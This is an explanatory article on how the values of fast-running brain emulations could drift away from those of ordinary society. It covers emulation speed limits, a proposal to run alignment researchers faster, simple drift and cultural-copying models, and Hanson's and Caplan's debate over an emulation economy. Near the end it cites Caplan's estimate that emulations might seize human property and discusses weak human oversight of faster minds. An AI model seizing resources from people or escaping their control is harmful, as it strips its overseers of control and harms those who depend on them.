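# Value divergence between accelerated minds and the rest of humanity

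## What an accelerated mind is, and why its values might change

An accelerated mind, or fast mind, is a human or human-derived mind that runs many times faster than a biological brain. The most plausible way to create one is brain emulation, in which a computer program reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even insect brain emulation is at an early stage. The idea still attracts interest because a fast mind could fit decades or centuries of thought into a few calendar months, and some people want to use that time on problems that ordinary researchers may not solve soon enough.

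Someone who lives through centuries of thought while everyone else lives through a single year may no longer want the same things as the people who sent them. Value divergence is the distance, at a given moment, between the values of fast minds and those of ordinary society, meaning the people who live at biological speed. How large that distance would grow, and whether anyone should mind, are open questions. There is no accelerated human to observe, so people who study these questions have to rely on models, forecasts, and cases that are similar in some respects, such as distant officials, isolated communities, individuals over a long life, and groups of AI agents.

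### Emulation, speed and subjective time

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, whatever happens inside it. An emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. Similarly, there is much reason to expect a program to judge a new situation as the person would have only if it copies the causes of the person's judgments.

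Such a program can run fast because neurons are slow. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, and its impulses travel at most about a hundred metres a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second and pass signals at a large fraction of the speed of light. An emulation simulates the brain in short time steps. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, a computer that takes a tenth of a millisecond to compute each step runs the mind at human speed, and one that takes a thousandth of that runs it a thousand times faster. The mind doesn't feel hurried, because its simulated surroundings speed up with it, but the outside world appears to slow down.

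The speed-up, s, is the number of years a fast mind experiences in one calendar year, so subjective time is calendar time multiplied by s.

| Calendar time | s = 5 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 5 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 11.6 days |
| One minute | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 16.7 hours | 1.9 years |
| One day | 5 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
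| One year | 5 years | a century | a millennium | a million years |

The short intervals matter as much as the long ones. At 1,000 times human speed, which is about what the economist Robin Hanson forecasts for a typical emulation, a sentence that takes a biological colleague ten seconds to say lasts almost three subjective hours for the listener. A reply to an email that takes twelve hours arrives after sixteen subjective months. An emulation could still exchange letters with biological humans at that speed but couldn't hold a conversation with them, so if it wanted a companion to talk to, it would have to find one who runs about as fast.

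It is disputed how many of the speeds in the table are achievable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo whose author made rough hardware estimates with an AI model's help, predicts that the first emulations will run at one to five times human speed. Each would need some 20,000 graphics processors, mainly to hold the state of all the synapses in memory. The processors must all finish each step and exchange results before the next step starts. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, which fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed but not the 10 available at ten times. At a hundred times, only one microsecond is available, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network. The largest simulation the memo cites, with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors, ran at 1/120 of real time.

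These limits come from present hardware and from copying the brain very literally. The memo also cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work might need only about a thousandth of the computing that detailed biophysics does, so a compressed emulation could need far less computing and perhaps run faster. But it expresses doubt that a compressed copy would stay true to the person over months and years, so the fastest copies may be the ones whose long-run behaviour deserves least trust. If five times human speed turned out to be the ceiling, an emulation would experience fifteen years in three calendar years. Value divergence would still be a problem, but one comparable to that of a long posting abroad, which people have dealt with before.

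### The proposal to run researchers faster

The most relevant reason here for wanting fast minds comes from AI safety. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and many who work on it fear that dangerous systems will arrive before the research is finished. The usual remedies are to slow AI down or to make alignment researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue, discusses another option, which is to copy existing researchers into software and run them faster. The participants included David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who had presented the plan; Anders Sandberg, co-author of a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation; and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The dialogue's organiser compared the plan with OpenAI's project to build an automated alignment scientist. The human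 version was attractive because a mind that starts out as a person might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

Davidad estimated that imaging one human brain in ten years with light-sheet microscopes would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or about $120 billion in total. A faster X-ray method might cut the imaging equipment cost to $3 billion if the size and shape of synapses turned out to reveal enough about their chemistry.

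Readers of the dialogue disagreed about what the speed would achieve. One thought that a community of unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work could solve alignment, if it can be solved. Another guessed that they would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and that everyone would die at the end of the hundred years. Both readers seem to assume that the researchers would still want the same things after a century.

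Davidad was less hopeful than the title suggests. He wrote in the comments that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even with this solved, he did not think the plan would save the world, which was part of why he was not pursuing it. A copy with frozen synapses could answer questions for a short while, but it could not master a new field and could hardly acquire new convictions. The ability to be changed by experience would make a century of research worth having, but it also lets the researcher's values change, and it's hard to see how anyone could prevent that while keeping the ability to learn.

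### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. When their report appeared in October 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest so far covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and the largest piece of one mapped down to the synapse measures about a cubic millimetre. Even a mouse brain would be expensive to map. Schons's *Building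 Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone, though AI has since sharply reduced that kind of labour.

Models built on these maps can already produce behaviour. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes about 140,000 simplified neurons that steer a virtual body towards food, stop it to groom, and make it eat. The company acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, plasticity and hormonal change, and that separately trained controllers move the legs. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation will come eventually, but is likely a few decades off. In the 2026 memo's forecast, AI that matches human abilities comes first, and even with its help a human emulation would take roughly another year. If so, fast human researchers would arrive too late for the job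 davidad's plan gave them, unless governments had halted AI development in the meantime.

### What an emulation would owe its original

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), the AI alignment theorist Cole Wyeth treats a person and their faster emulation as an existence proof that a more capable mind can share the aims of a less capable one. He writes that he would not exploit his own emulation and that, as the emulation, he would not scheme against his original. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, wanting her to survive and trying to remove dangers to her. He also believes that some people's emulations would agree with their originals almost perfectly, and would act to fulfil the wishes the original had before the copying.

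He grants two exceptions. First, someone could break the bond by running the upload 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane", though he thinks any competent scheme would avoid this. Second, even without mistreatment, he expects the emulation to drift away from the original's state of mind after a one-time upload, unless someone acts to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying her just to keep understanding her goals, and he suspects that under most conditions the strong form of agreement decays into the weak one, or worse.

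Speed makes that study harder. At a speed-up of 100, the original provides only one year of new evidence about herself for every century the emulation lives. She also changes during that time, but only as much as a person does in a year.

Wyeth bases his case on introspection and what he sees as the lack of a good counterargument, which is thin support for a claim about minds in conditions nobody has lived in. His weaker claim is modest enough to be believable, but even if true it would guarantee little. People often love their parents and would protect them from harm, yet vote against everything they stand for. Affection of this kind might keep the original safe, but it would not make the emulation a reliable representative, someone who acts for another person or group (the principal) as the principal would wish. The connection is weaker still if the principal is all of humanity. Wyeth advocates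 only aligning one mind to one person and says he does not believe in "human values" as such. A team of fast researchers working on AI safety would be acting for billions of people, few of whom they had ever met.

One reader argued more bluntly in a comment on Wyeth's post that, since their own values had changed in ten years at normal speed, a much faster copy would diverge quickly. The copy's very different experience of the world would add to the divergence. For example, ordinary conversation would bore it. The reply was that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the change already holds the new values. The reader could also imagine becoming, after several centuries, someone who would horrify their present self.

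### Bad copies and changed copies

An emulation might also have the wrong values from the start. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who favours other ways of raising human intelligence, argues this in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). Much of what a person values depends on structures beneath the cortex, which are physiologically more varied than the cortex and would take substantially more scientific work to model accurately. Builders in a hurry would copy what they could and fill the gaps with whatever seemed to function. The result could be a human-like mind with distorted or alien values, and its builders could mistake it for a success if its reasoning were intact.

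Benson-Tilsen calls this "value drift", but the term is more useful for any change over time in what a person or group values, whatever the cause and whether or not it is an improvement. The remedy for a bad copy is better neuroscience and better testing before anyone relies on it. Value drift can happen even to a perfect copy, just as it happens to people, so better scanning would not prevent it. It is the harder problem for anyone who wants fast minds to represent slow ones, and speed makes it worse.

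In practice, it can be difficult to tell whether an emulation has changed because of a copying flaw or because of ordinary experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are poorly understood and sensitive to small chemical differences. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and losing sleep impairs memory formation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk and reason like the original on its first day, then diverge as someone does under chronic exposure to a drug, remaining recognisably the same person but with altered learning, moods and personality. An observer who met it after fifty subjective years could not easily tell which cause was responsible. Comparing emulations of several people might help, since a faulty rule would tend to push them in similar directions even if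 they had led different lives.

A faithful copy can change for several reasons, one of which is chance. Two emulations started from one scan in the same second will soon read different books and work with different colleagues, and after fifty subjective years they may disagree about things they once agreed on. This drift has no preferred direction, so it would partly cancel out in the average across many minds with independent lives, even as individual minds grew further apart.

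Only some effects of ageing apply to an emulation. It has no arteries to harden, but it still accumulates memories and habits. The reader who argued with Wyeth conceded that preferences become more stable with age, but insisted that they keep changing over decades and that people are bad at predicting what they will want. Nobody knows what happens to preferences after 150 years of life, because nobody has lived that long.

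Social pressure follows from the table above. If fast minds can hold conversations only with each other, they will also get their praise, gossip and sense of what is normal from each other. This pressure makes the values of a group's members more alike, so individual changes do not average out, and the values of a thousand researchers could shift in the same direction.

An accelerated mind might also change its values because of new arguments, which is hard to count as a malfunction. People who send researchers away to think for a century want them to return with new conclusions, and some of those may be about what is worth wanting. Even if the researchers change their values for a good reason, they have still diverged from the people who sent them, who have never heard that reason.

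Selection can change the values of a population of emulations even if no individual emulation changes its mind. If operators copy the emulations that work longest without complaint and stop running the rest, whatever values go with that temperament become more common.

Speed affects these causes differently. Chance, ageing and argument depend on subjective time, so a speed-up of 1,000 produces a thousand years' worth of each in one calendar year. Selection depends on how often somebody decides which minds to copy, which may be only once a year, with the annual budget, if the people deciding live at ordinary speed. Social pressure depends on how much of a fast mind's company is also fast. That share is likely to be high long before s reaches 1,000, because even at a hundred times human speed, a fast mind waits an hour and forty minutes when an ordinary-speed friend stops for a minute to think.

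## A simple model of how speed and contact determine divergence

The model below illustrates how much speed could increase value divergence and how contact with ordinary society could reduce it. It uses equations from physics and evolutionary biology and is not a published forecast. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, discusses whole simulated societies running at great speed and warns that outsiders would find it hard to follow events inside them even at moderate speed-ups, but gives no equation for how the inhabitants' values would change.

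Suppose we measure on a 100-point scale how strongly someone believes that children should obey their parents. Real values have many dimensions, but one is enough to show the effect of speed.

### Drift in isolation

Take a single fast mind that hears nothing from outside. Each subjective year its position moves by a random amount, as likely up as down, whatever happened the year before. Let σ (sigma) be the typical size of a year's move, or more exactly its standard deviation. Moves in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total grows more slowly than the number of years. What adds up is the variance, the square of the standard deviation: σ² after one year, 2σ² after two, nσ² after n. The typical distance from the starting point after n years is therefore σ√n. In t calendar years a fast mind lives through s × t subjective years, which gives

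spread = σ√(st)

At s = 1,000, one calendar year produces about 32 times the ordinary yearly spread. If σ is one point, a person at ordinary speed typically ends up seven points from where they began after fifty years, while the fast mind ends up 32 points away after one year. Ordinary society also drifts during that year, but too little to change the total much.

Changes in a steady direction add up rather than cancel. If every subjective year also adds the same small amount μ (mu), the total after t calendar years is μst, so one calendar year at s = 1,000 brings 1,000 times the ordinary yearly change. Palaeontologists estimate the random and directional parts together using a general random walk. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* explains that the expected change and the variance in this model both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

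This means that even a weak drift in one direction eventually outweighs chance. Suppose μ is a tenth of a point a year. Over fifty ordinary years it adds five points, which would be hard to distinguish with confidence from seven points of random movement. The two contributions become equal after (σ/μ)² subjective years, which is a hundred years here, or about five calendar weeks for a mind at s = 1,000. By the end of the calendar year, the drift alone would have carried that mind across the whole scale. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) describes the same effect in fossils, where a weak but persistent pressure that looks like noise over short spans shows up as a trend over long ones. So a lifetime of observing people at ordinary speed could miss the tendency that would matter most in a fast mind.

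### A pull from ordinary society

Now let the fast mind talk to ordinary people, and suppose that their arguments and reactions close a fixed fraction c of the gap each calendar year. The rate is per calendar year because ordinary people talk, write and change their minds at ordinary speed. In symbols, with x for the gap and dW for the random part,

dx = −cx dt + σ√s dW

Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains it as a contest between a steady pull towards a centre and random movement away from it. The random movement adds σ²s to the variance each calendar year. The pull removes 2c times whatever variance there is, since shrinking a gap by one per cent shrinks its square by about two. The two balance when

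variance = σ²s / 2c

The typical gap is σ√(s/2c), so it grows with the square root of the speed-up. Steady drift in one direction produces a long-run gap of μs/c, which is proportional to the speed-up.

The table uses σ = 1 point, μ = 0.1 and c = 0.1. At this value of c, the pull alone would halve a gap in about seven calendar years. Figures of 100 or more mean only that the mind would reach the end of the scale.

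| Speed-up | Random change, one isolated year | Steady change, one isolated year | Random gap, long run with contact | Steady gap, long run with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 71 | 1,000 |

The gaps take decades of calendar time to reach their long-run values, longer than a crash research project would last. Over one calendar year at s = 1,000, contact of this strength cuts the random gap only from 32 points to 30. To keep a fast mind's gap at the 2.2 points typical at ordinary speed, c would have to rise a thousandfold, enough to halve a gap in two and a half days. In this model, the pull of contact has to grow in proportion to s or the gap widens. This leaves aside the burden that such strong contact would place on the fast mind.

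### Why a library is not enough

A fast mind could take a library with it and read at its own speed, so the pull from reading would act in subjective time and keep up with the drift. If reading closes a fraction k of the gap each subjective year, the typical distance from the values in the library settles at σ/√(2k), whatever the speed-up. Similarly, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that training a language model on a fixed set of example texts puts a finite limit on how far its language can drift, while training that rewards only correct answers sets no such limit.

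But the library pulls towards the past, because most of its authors are dead and the living ones will keep changing their minds after the collection closes. This staleness is slight for a project lasting one calendar year but would be significant over twenty.

New questions are a bigger difficulty, even in a short project. After four subjective centuries, the researchers may be arguing about whether two copies who have merged must still keep the promises each made separately. Ordinary people have never had to settle that, so no book records their answer. On such questions the pull is zero and the isolation formula applies. The researchers also interpret what they read through their changed values, and a book can't correct them as a living correspondent could if they misunderstood her.

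### Groups and random copying

If a hundred fast minds drifted independently, their average would drift only a tenth as far as any one of them, or about three points in a calendar year at s = 1,000. Averaging would not reduce a steady drift that they all shared. But fast minds will influence one another, so random drift can also move the whole group.

The usual way to study this is the neutral model of cultural copying, which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman adapted from genetics in 1981. The model has N people, each holding one of several opinions. In every generation, N newcomers replace them, and each newcomer copies the opinion of a random member of the previous generation. No opinion has any advantage, but some spread and others vanish because some people happen to have more imitators.

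Variety here is the probability that two randomly chosen members disagree. Two newcomers copy the same person with probability 1/N, in which case they agree. Otherwise they disagree as often as two members of the previous generation did. So each generation multiplies variety by (1 − 1/N) on average. Geneticists often write 1/(2N) instead of 1/N, as *Evolution as Explanation* (2022) does, because many organisms carry two copies of each gene, whereas a person in this model holds one opinion.

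In a community of 100 minds at s = 1,000, with generations of 25 subjective years, 40 generations pass in a calendar year. The share of variety that survives the year is 0.99 to the power of 40, or 67 per cent. A community of the same size at ordinary speed would take a thousand years to lose as much.

A group that loses variety also diverges from the rest of humanity. If many groups start evenly split on a yes-or-no question, their average stays at an even split, but a typical group ends up about 29 percentage points away from it. A team that started as a fair sample of humanity could come back four to one in favour of something on which humanity is evenly divided, even if nobody on the team had heard a good argument for it.

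N in this model should be the effective population size, which usually differs from the headcount. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, define it as (N − 1) divided by the variance in how many imitators each person has. If newcomers copy only R of the N members, the effective size is R. With five role models in each generation, the hundred fast minds would lose half their variety in about three generations, or less than a calendar month.

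Copies of one person make the effective number smaller in two ways. As a sample of humanity, a hundred copies of one researcher count as one person, because they start with the same opinions and so have no variety to lose by chance. Later they are likely to admire the same colleagues and find the same arguments persuasive, which concentrates influence. A narrow start can keep the effective number low for generations. Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population of 1,000 that had fallen to ten people ten generations earlier, which has an effective size of only about 92, although they note that culture may recover from such an event much faster than genes do.

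The arithmetic leaves out innovation. In *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape*, variety settles at a level proportional to the effective population size times the rate at which new variants appear, so an inventive group need not become uniform. However, ordinary society has never considered the new opinions, so innovation can restore variety within the group while widening its gap with ordinary society. Newcomers are a better remedy. Deffner and colleagues found that even a little migration between two simulated populations kept variety high, and that raising the rate further added little. At s = 1,000, though, a generation lasts nine calendar days, so a few newcomers per generation would mean new arrivals every week or so.

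The choice of 25 years is arbitrary too, since emulations need not die or retire, and colleagues copy one another's opinions far more often than once a generation. If they copied opinions every five years and N were still 100, the loss in a calendar year would be 87 per cent. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* by estimating N from historical changes in the frequencies of verb forms and spellings. The choice of generation length then affects only the units, not the loss per year.

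### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, σ is the same per subjective year at every speed. Robin Hanson makes a similar assumption in his Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He sees no reason why digital minds should have very different natural rates of drift, and expects them to reach any given cultural distance sooner because they are faster. This is a reasonable default, but fast minds experience fewer outside events per subjective year. At s = 1,000, for example, 4,000 subjective years pass between American presidential elections. If outside events cause much of the lasting change in people's values, σ could be lower for isolated minds.

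The assumption that changes persist is more doubtful. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) tested it on American survey questions put to the same adults three times, about two years apart. In 71 per cent of 536 cases, the answers fitted a fixed disposition with temporary fluctuations around it. Lasting change fitted better in only 16 per cent. A fixed disposition acts like the library, as a pull that works in subjective time, and it would cap the random gap at every speed. However, a four-year study could easily miss a slow drift, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that values change after major life transitions.

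The best data on cultural change over centuries concern objects. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compiles 573 rates of change in the dimensions of things such as arrowheads, pots and longhouses. Its fitted curve implies a typical change of 2.2 per cent over one year and 42 per cent over a thousand. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the thousand-year change is about 16 times the one-year change. A random walk would make it 32 times as large, and steady change in one direction would make it 1,000 times as large. Reversals and practical limits probably explain the shortfall, since an arrowhead that grows too large stops being useful. It is less clear what would limit moral opinions. Still, Perreault's result is a reason to treat the thousandfold figure as an extreme case rather than the expected one.

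Chance can also push a trait in one direction. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, describe a model in which artisans copy an object with random errors proportional to its size. The errors average zero, yet the objects tend to shrink over time because artisans copy small ones more accurately. The paper also reports that the neutral model has done poorly under closer testing. First names and dog breeds that gain popularity fastest also lose it fastest, a pattern that random copying does not produce, although the model had seemed to fit both cases before researchers noticed this.

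The contact equation assumes that contact brings values together. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, a period of rapid globalisation, and found that national values had moved further apart overall. In Australia the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. The values of neighbouring countries did become more alike. For some values, c may be close to zero or even negative between societies that live very differently, and fast minds and ordinary people would live more differently than Australians and Pakistanis do.

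### What would fix σ and c

If emulations existed, σ would be fairly easy to measure. Experimenters could start twenty copies from one scan, keep them apart, and ask each one the same questions every subjective year. The average change in their answers would estimate μ, and the spread among them would estimate σ. It would confirm the random walk if the variance kept rising in proportion to time, whereas levelling off would indicate a pull inside the mind. Repeating the test at several speeds would show whether σ depends on s, and repeating it with scans of different people would show how much σ varies from person to person. Until then, the nearest substitute is a survey that interviews the same people at least three times, since two interviews cannot separate a lasting change from a passing one.

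Estimating c requires repeated measurements of the gap while contact continues. The standard method is to regress each measurement on the one before. If 90 per cent of a gap typically remains after a year, c is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) applies this method to the frequency of mains electricity, which wanders around a set value while the grid's controls pull it back. With people, researchers could mistake a shared cause for the effect of contact, for instance if both societies changed their minds after reading about the same discovery. To rule that out, they would have to give otherwise similar groups different amounts of contact and compare how quickly their gaps close.

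## What forecasts of emulation societies say about life at different speeds

The equations above take the speed-up as given and leave out where fast minds would live, whom they would talk to and how long their society would last. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Robin Hanson tries to work these things out in more detail than anyone else has. He assumes that emulations have become cheap to make and compete for jobs, then applies standard physics, economics and sociology to the society they would form. His conclusions build on one another, and they become less reliable as he moves from circuits to markets to feelings.

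### What speed costs

Because a brain consists of billions of slow cells working at once, an operator can run an emulation twice as fast by giving each processor half as many neurons to simulate, which roughly doubles the hardware and the cost. The book's chapter *Scales* estimates the speed at which this proportion stops holding. Circuit boards carry signals one million to 300 million times faster than nerve fibres do, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster than neurons react. If a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain, though according to the chapter, energy and cooling could lower this limit.

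Hanson's proportion describes what the physics of circuits allows rather than what anyone can build. It holds only if engineers remove a bottleneck in today's processors, which need time to exchange results after every step. The 2026 memo's estimate of about five times human speed came from that delay.

If cost is proportional to speed, running one mind at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as running 1,000 minds at human speed, and either gives 1,000 years of thought per calendar year. The reason to pay for a single fast mind is that some work has to be done in sequence or by one mind.

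### Why about a thousand

In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson writes that firms would speed up minds that are racing a competitor, negotiating, or holding the whole design of a large program in memory. They would also run sleep and leisure fast so that workers returned to work sooner.

Signal delay has the opposite effect. Hanson assumes that two emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals between them take less time than their reactions. For emulations at s = 1,000, he puts the limit at 15 kilometres. Assuming a reaction time of a tenth of a second at human speed gives the same figure. At s = 1,000 the reaction time shrinks to a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometres, or 15 each way. The maximum distance is inversely proportional to the emulations' speed.

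The table applies this to speeds spaced by a factor of eight. The London to San Francisco column assumes that signals travel at the speed of light, though they are slower in real cables.

| Speed-up | Range for natural conversation | Subjective wait, London to San Francisco and back | Calendar length of a 100-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.06 seconds | 100 years |
| 125 | 120 km | 7 seconds | 10 months |
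| 1,000 | 15 km | 1 minute | 5 weeks |
| 8,000 | 1.9 km | 8 minutes | 5 days |
| 64,000 | 230 m | 1 hour | 14 hours |

Above s = 1,000, an emulation can no longer chat with everyone in a large city. At lower speeds, Hanson expects jobs to change before a career ends, because he assumes that the economy doubles every calendar month. A month lasts 83 subjective years at s = 1,000 but only eight at s = 100. His estimate of the typical speed therefore depends partly on physics and the size of a city, and partly on his assumption about economic growth. If the economy grew more slowly, slower minds could have stable careers too, and the typical speed might be much lower.

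### Speed classes and separate cultures

Emulations who often talk to each other would want to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to clump, with each clump about eight times faster than the next slower one. Physics doesn't determine the ratio, but some clumping seems likely for the same reason that people who work together keep similar hours.

The clumps would also be social classes. Bosses would run faster than their staff to coordinate more of the work. They would be richer and win more arguments, and Hanson thinks speed itself would become a mark of status. The classes could still mix, because a slow emulation can move to faster hardware for a meeting. He imagines front-line managers speeding up to report to a very fast boss.

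A biological person can't speed up to talk with an emulation, so the emulation has to slow down. If an emulation that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed slows to human speed for an hour's conversation, about six subjective weeks pass for its colleagues. Hanson expects emulations who often talk to humans to run near human speed all the time. The emulations who know ordinary people best would then have some of the lowest status, and other emulations would be least likely to pick up opinions from them. Hanson himself forecasts that emulations would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect.

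Distance also separates fast minds from one another. Researchers running at s = 1,000 on a project split between London and San Francisco would experience a minute's silence after every remark to the other site, so they would write letters to colleagues there and have their arguments, jokes and friendships at their own site. Hanson suggests that cities may separate into regions for different speeds, and that emulations would visit "other speed cultures" as exotic travel destinations.

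Faster minds also have fewer others they can talk to. Moving up one class cuts the conversational range by a factor of eight and the area within it by 64. Each mind also needs eight times the hardware, so the same density of computers supports only 1/512 as many minds within range. A circle of a million people at s = 1,000 becomes one of about 2,000 at s = 8,000. In the copying model above, with generations of 25 subjective years, the larger circle would lose almost none of its variety of opinion by chance in a calendar year, and the smaller one would lose about 15 per cent. Even that loss is modest, so signal delay alone would not split a city of emulations into tiny sects. A team of a hundred researchers would be small at any speed, and its members could easily work within 15 kilometres of each other.

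Hanson expects the strongest divisions within a city to form around teams. In the larger labour markets, operators would copy a whole team at once, and its members would work together, socialise mostly with each other and retire together. He thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop distinct cultures. He also expects copies of the same person to share life advice drawn from their combined experience, but thinks the differences between team cultures would make that advice less useful. If he is right, ten copies of one research team would soon have ten different cultures, although they started with identical memories. The reasoning is plausible, but it extrapolates from human work groups, and nobody knows whether "quickly" means months or decades.

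Hanson also expects values to move back towards those he associates with farming societies, such as honour, order, hierarchy and religion, because competition would make emulations poor by pushing wages down to little more than the cost of hardware. In the earlier model this would be a steady drift shared by every community. His colleague Bryan Caplan objects in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, since richer people are more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replies that he meant the well-documented differences between rich and poor nations. Those differences support a correlation, but poor nations differ from rich ones in much besides income. The prediction also may not apply to a well-funded team of researchers, who need not be poor.

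### How long the era would last

Hanson expects the emulation era to last a year or two of calendar time, and he does not claim to know what happens after that. Emulations running at typical speed would experience that period as one or two thousand years, and faster ones as many more. He estimates the calendar time by extending a pattern in the foraging, farming and industrial eras, each of which grew much faster than the one before. As a check, he considers how fast machines could copy themselves. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

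Caplan calls monthly doubling of economic output the craziest claim in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Two years of it would multiply output about 17 million times. Caplan points to zoning, regulation and scarce resources, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that his book concerns what happens once people have cleared the obstacles. Caplan responds in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Bet On It, that growth this fast meets new obstacles at an accelerating rate. He predicts that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

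Caplan's argument is stronger, since three eras are very few data points and a printer can't copy the mine that supplies its materials. But slower growth would not necessarily reduce value divergence. If the era lasted fifty calendar years and its members still ran at s = 1,000, they would have 50,000 subjective years for their values to drift.

### The position of ordinary people

Ordinary humans in this forecast can no longer earn wages. They live away from the emulation cities on investment returns, and their total wealth grows quickly while their share of the world's wealth falls. Caplan objects to calling such people marginal, because owners are in charge of a company even if they never work in it. Hanson accepts that humans might own most of the emulation world for a while and direct its spare resources. But ownership would give them only weak control, because if a board of human shareholders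 met every month, the staff would experience 83 years between meetings.

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that emulations would treat humans as people today treat the retired. Robbing humans would threaten the laws and markets that everyone relies on, and emulations might keep direct social ties to humans. But the speeds he describes would make those ties harder to keep, because most emulations would be too fast to hold a conversation with a human and many would have no memory of the human era.

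Caplan also calculates that if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year is about 40 per cent. That figure requires about a hundred generations in the year. With generations of 25 subjective years and a speedup of s = 1,000, there would be 40, and the chance would be 18 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee. As Caplan complained, this does not rebut the argument. The argument's weak point is its assumption that every generation makes the decision afresh with the same odds. A stable legal system might make the risk much lower, and growing divergence in values might make it higher.

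### Minds that become set in their ways

In Hanson's forecast, an emulation running at the typical speed could not keep working for the whole era. He argues that complex systems lose flexibility as they adapt to particular conditions, much as large programs become harder to change after years of modification. A mind would be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more, and within a few subjective centuries it could no longer compete with younger minds. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he estimates that a useful career would last perhaps a century.

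The old mind would then retire to a slower speed, where it costs very little to run. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why this saving has a limit. Halving a mind's speed halves the computing it needs but not the memory, so below some speed, slowing it further saves nothing. Hanson's middle estimate for that speed is a ten-billionth of human speed. A mind running that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now.

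Growing inflexibility would limit how far a mind's values drift. Suppose a mind's values typically change at random by one point in the first year, as in the earlier model, and this yearly change shrinks by 2 per cent every subjective year. The yearly variances then add up to about 25, so the mind typically ends up no more than about five points from where it began, however long it runs. Without this shrinkage, it would typically be about 32 points away after a thousand subjective years.

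This protects an individual better than a community. At s = 1,000, a century-long career ends after five calendar weeks, so a project lasting one calendar year would need about ten generations of researchers. If each generation started with its teachers' final opinions and then independently drifted five points, the last would typically be 16 points from the first.

Rigid minds also adapt poorly to new conditions. Ordinary society would hardly change during those five weeks, but the researchers' field might change completely. An old researcher who had kept the values of the people outside might no longer understand the questions to which those values had to be applied. The young researchers who understood the questions would have learned their values from other fast minds.

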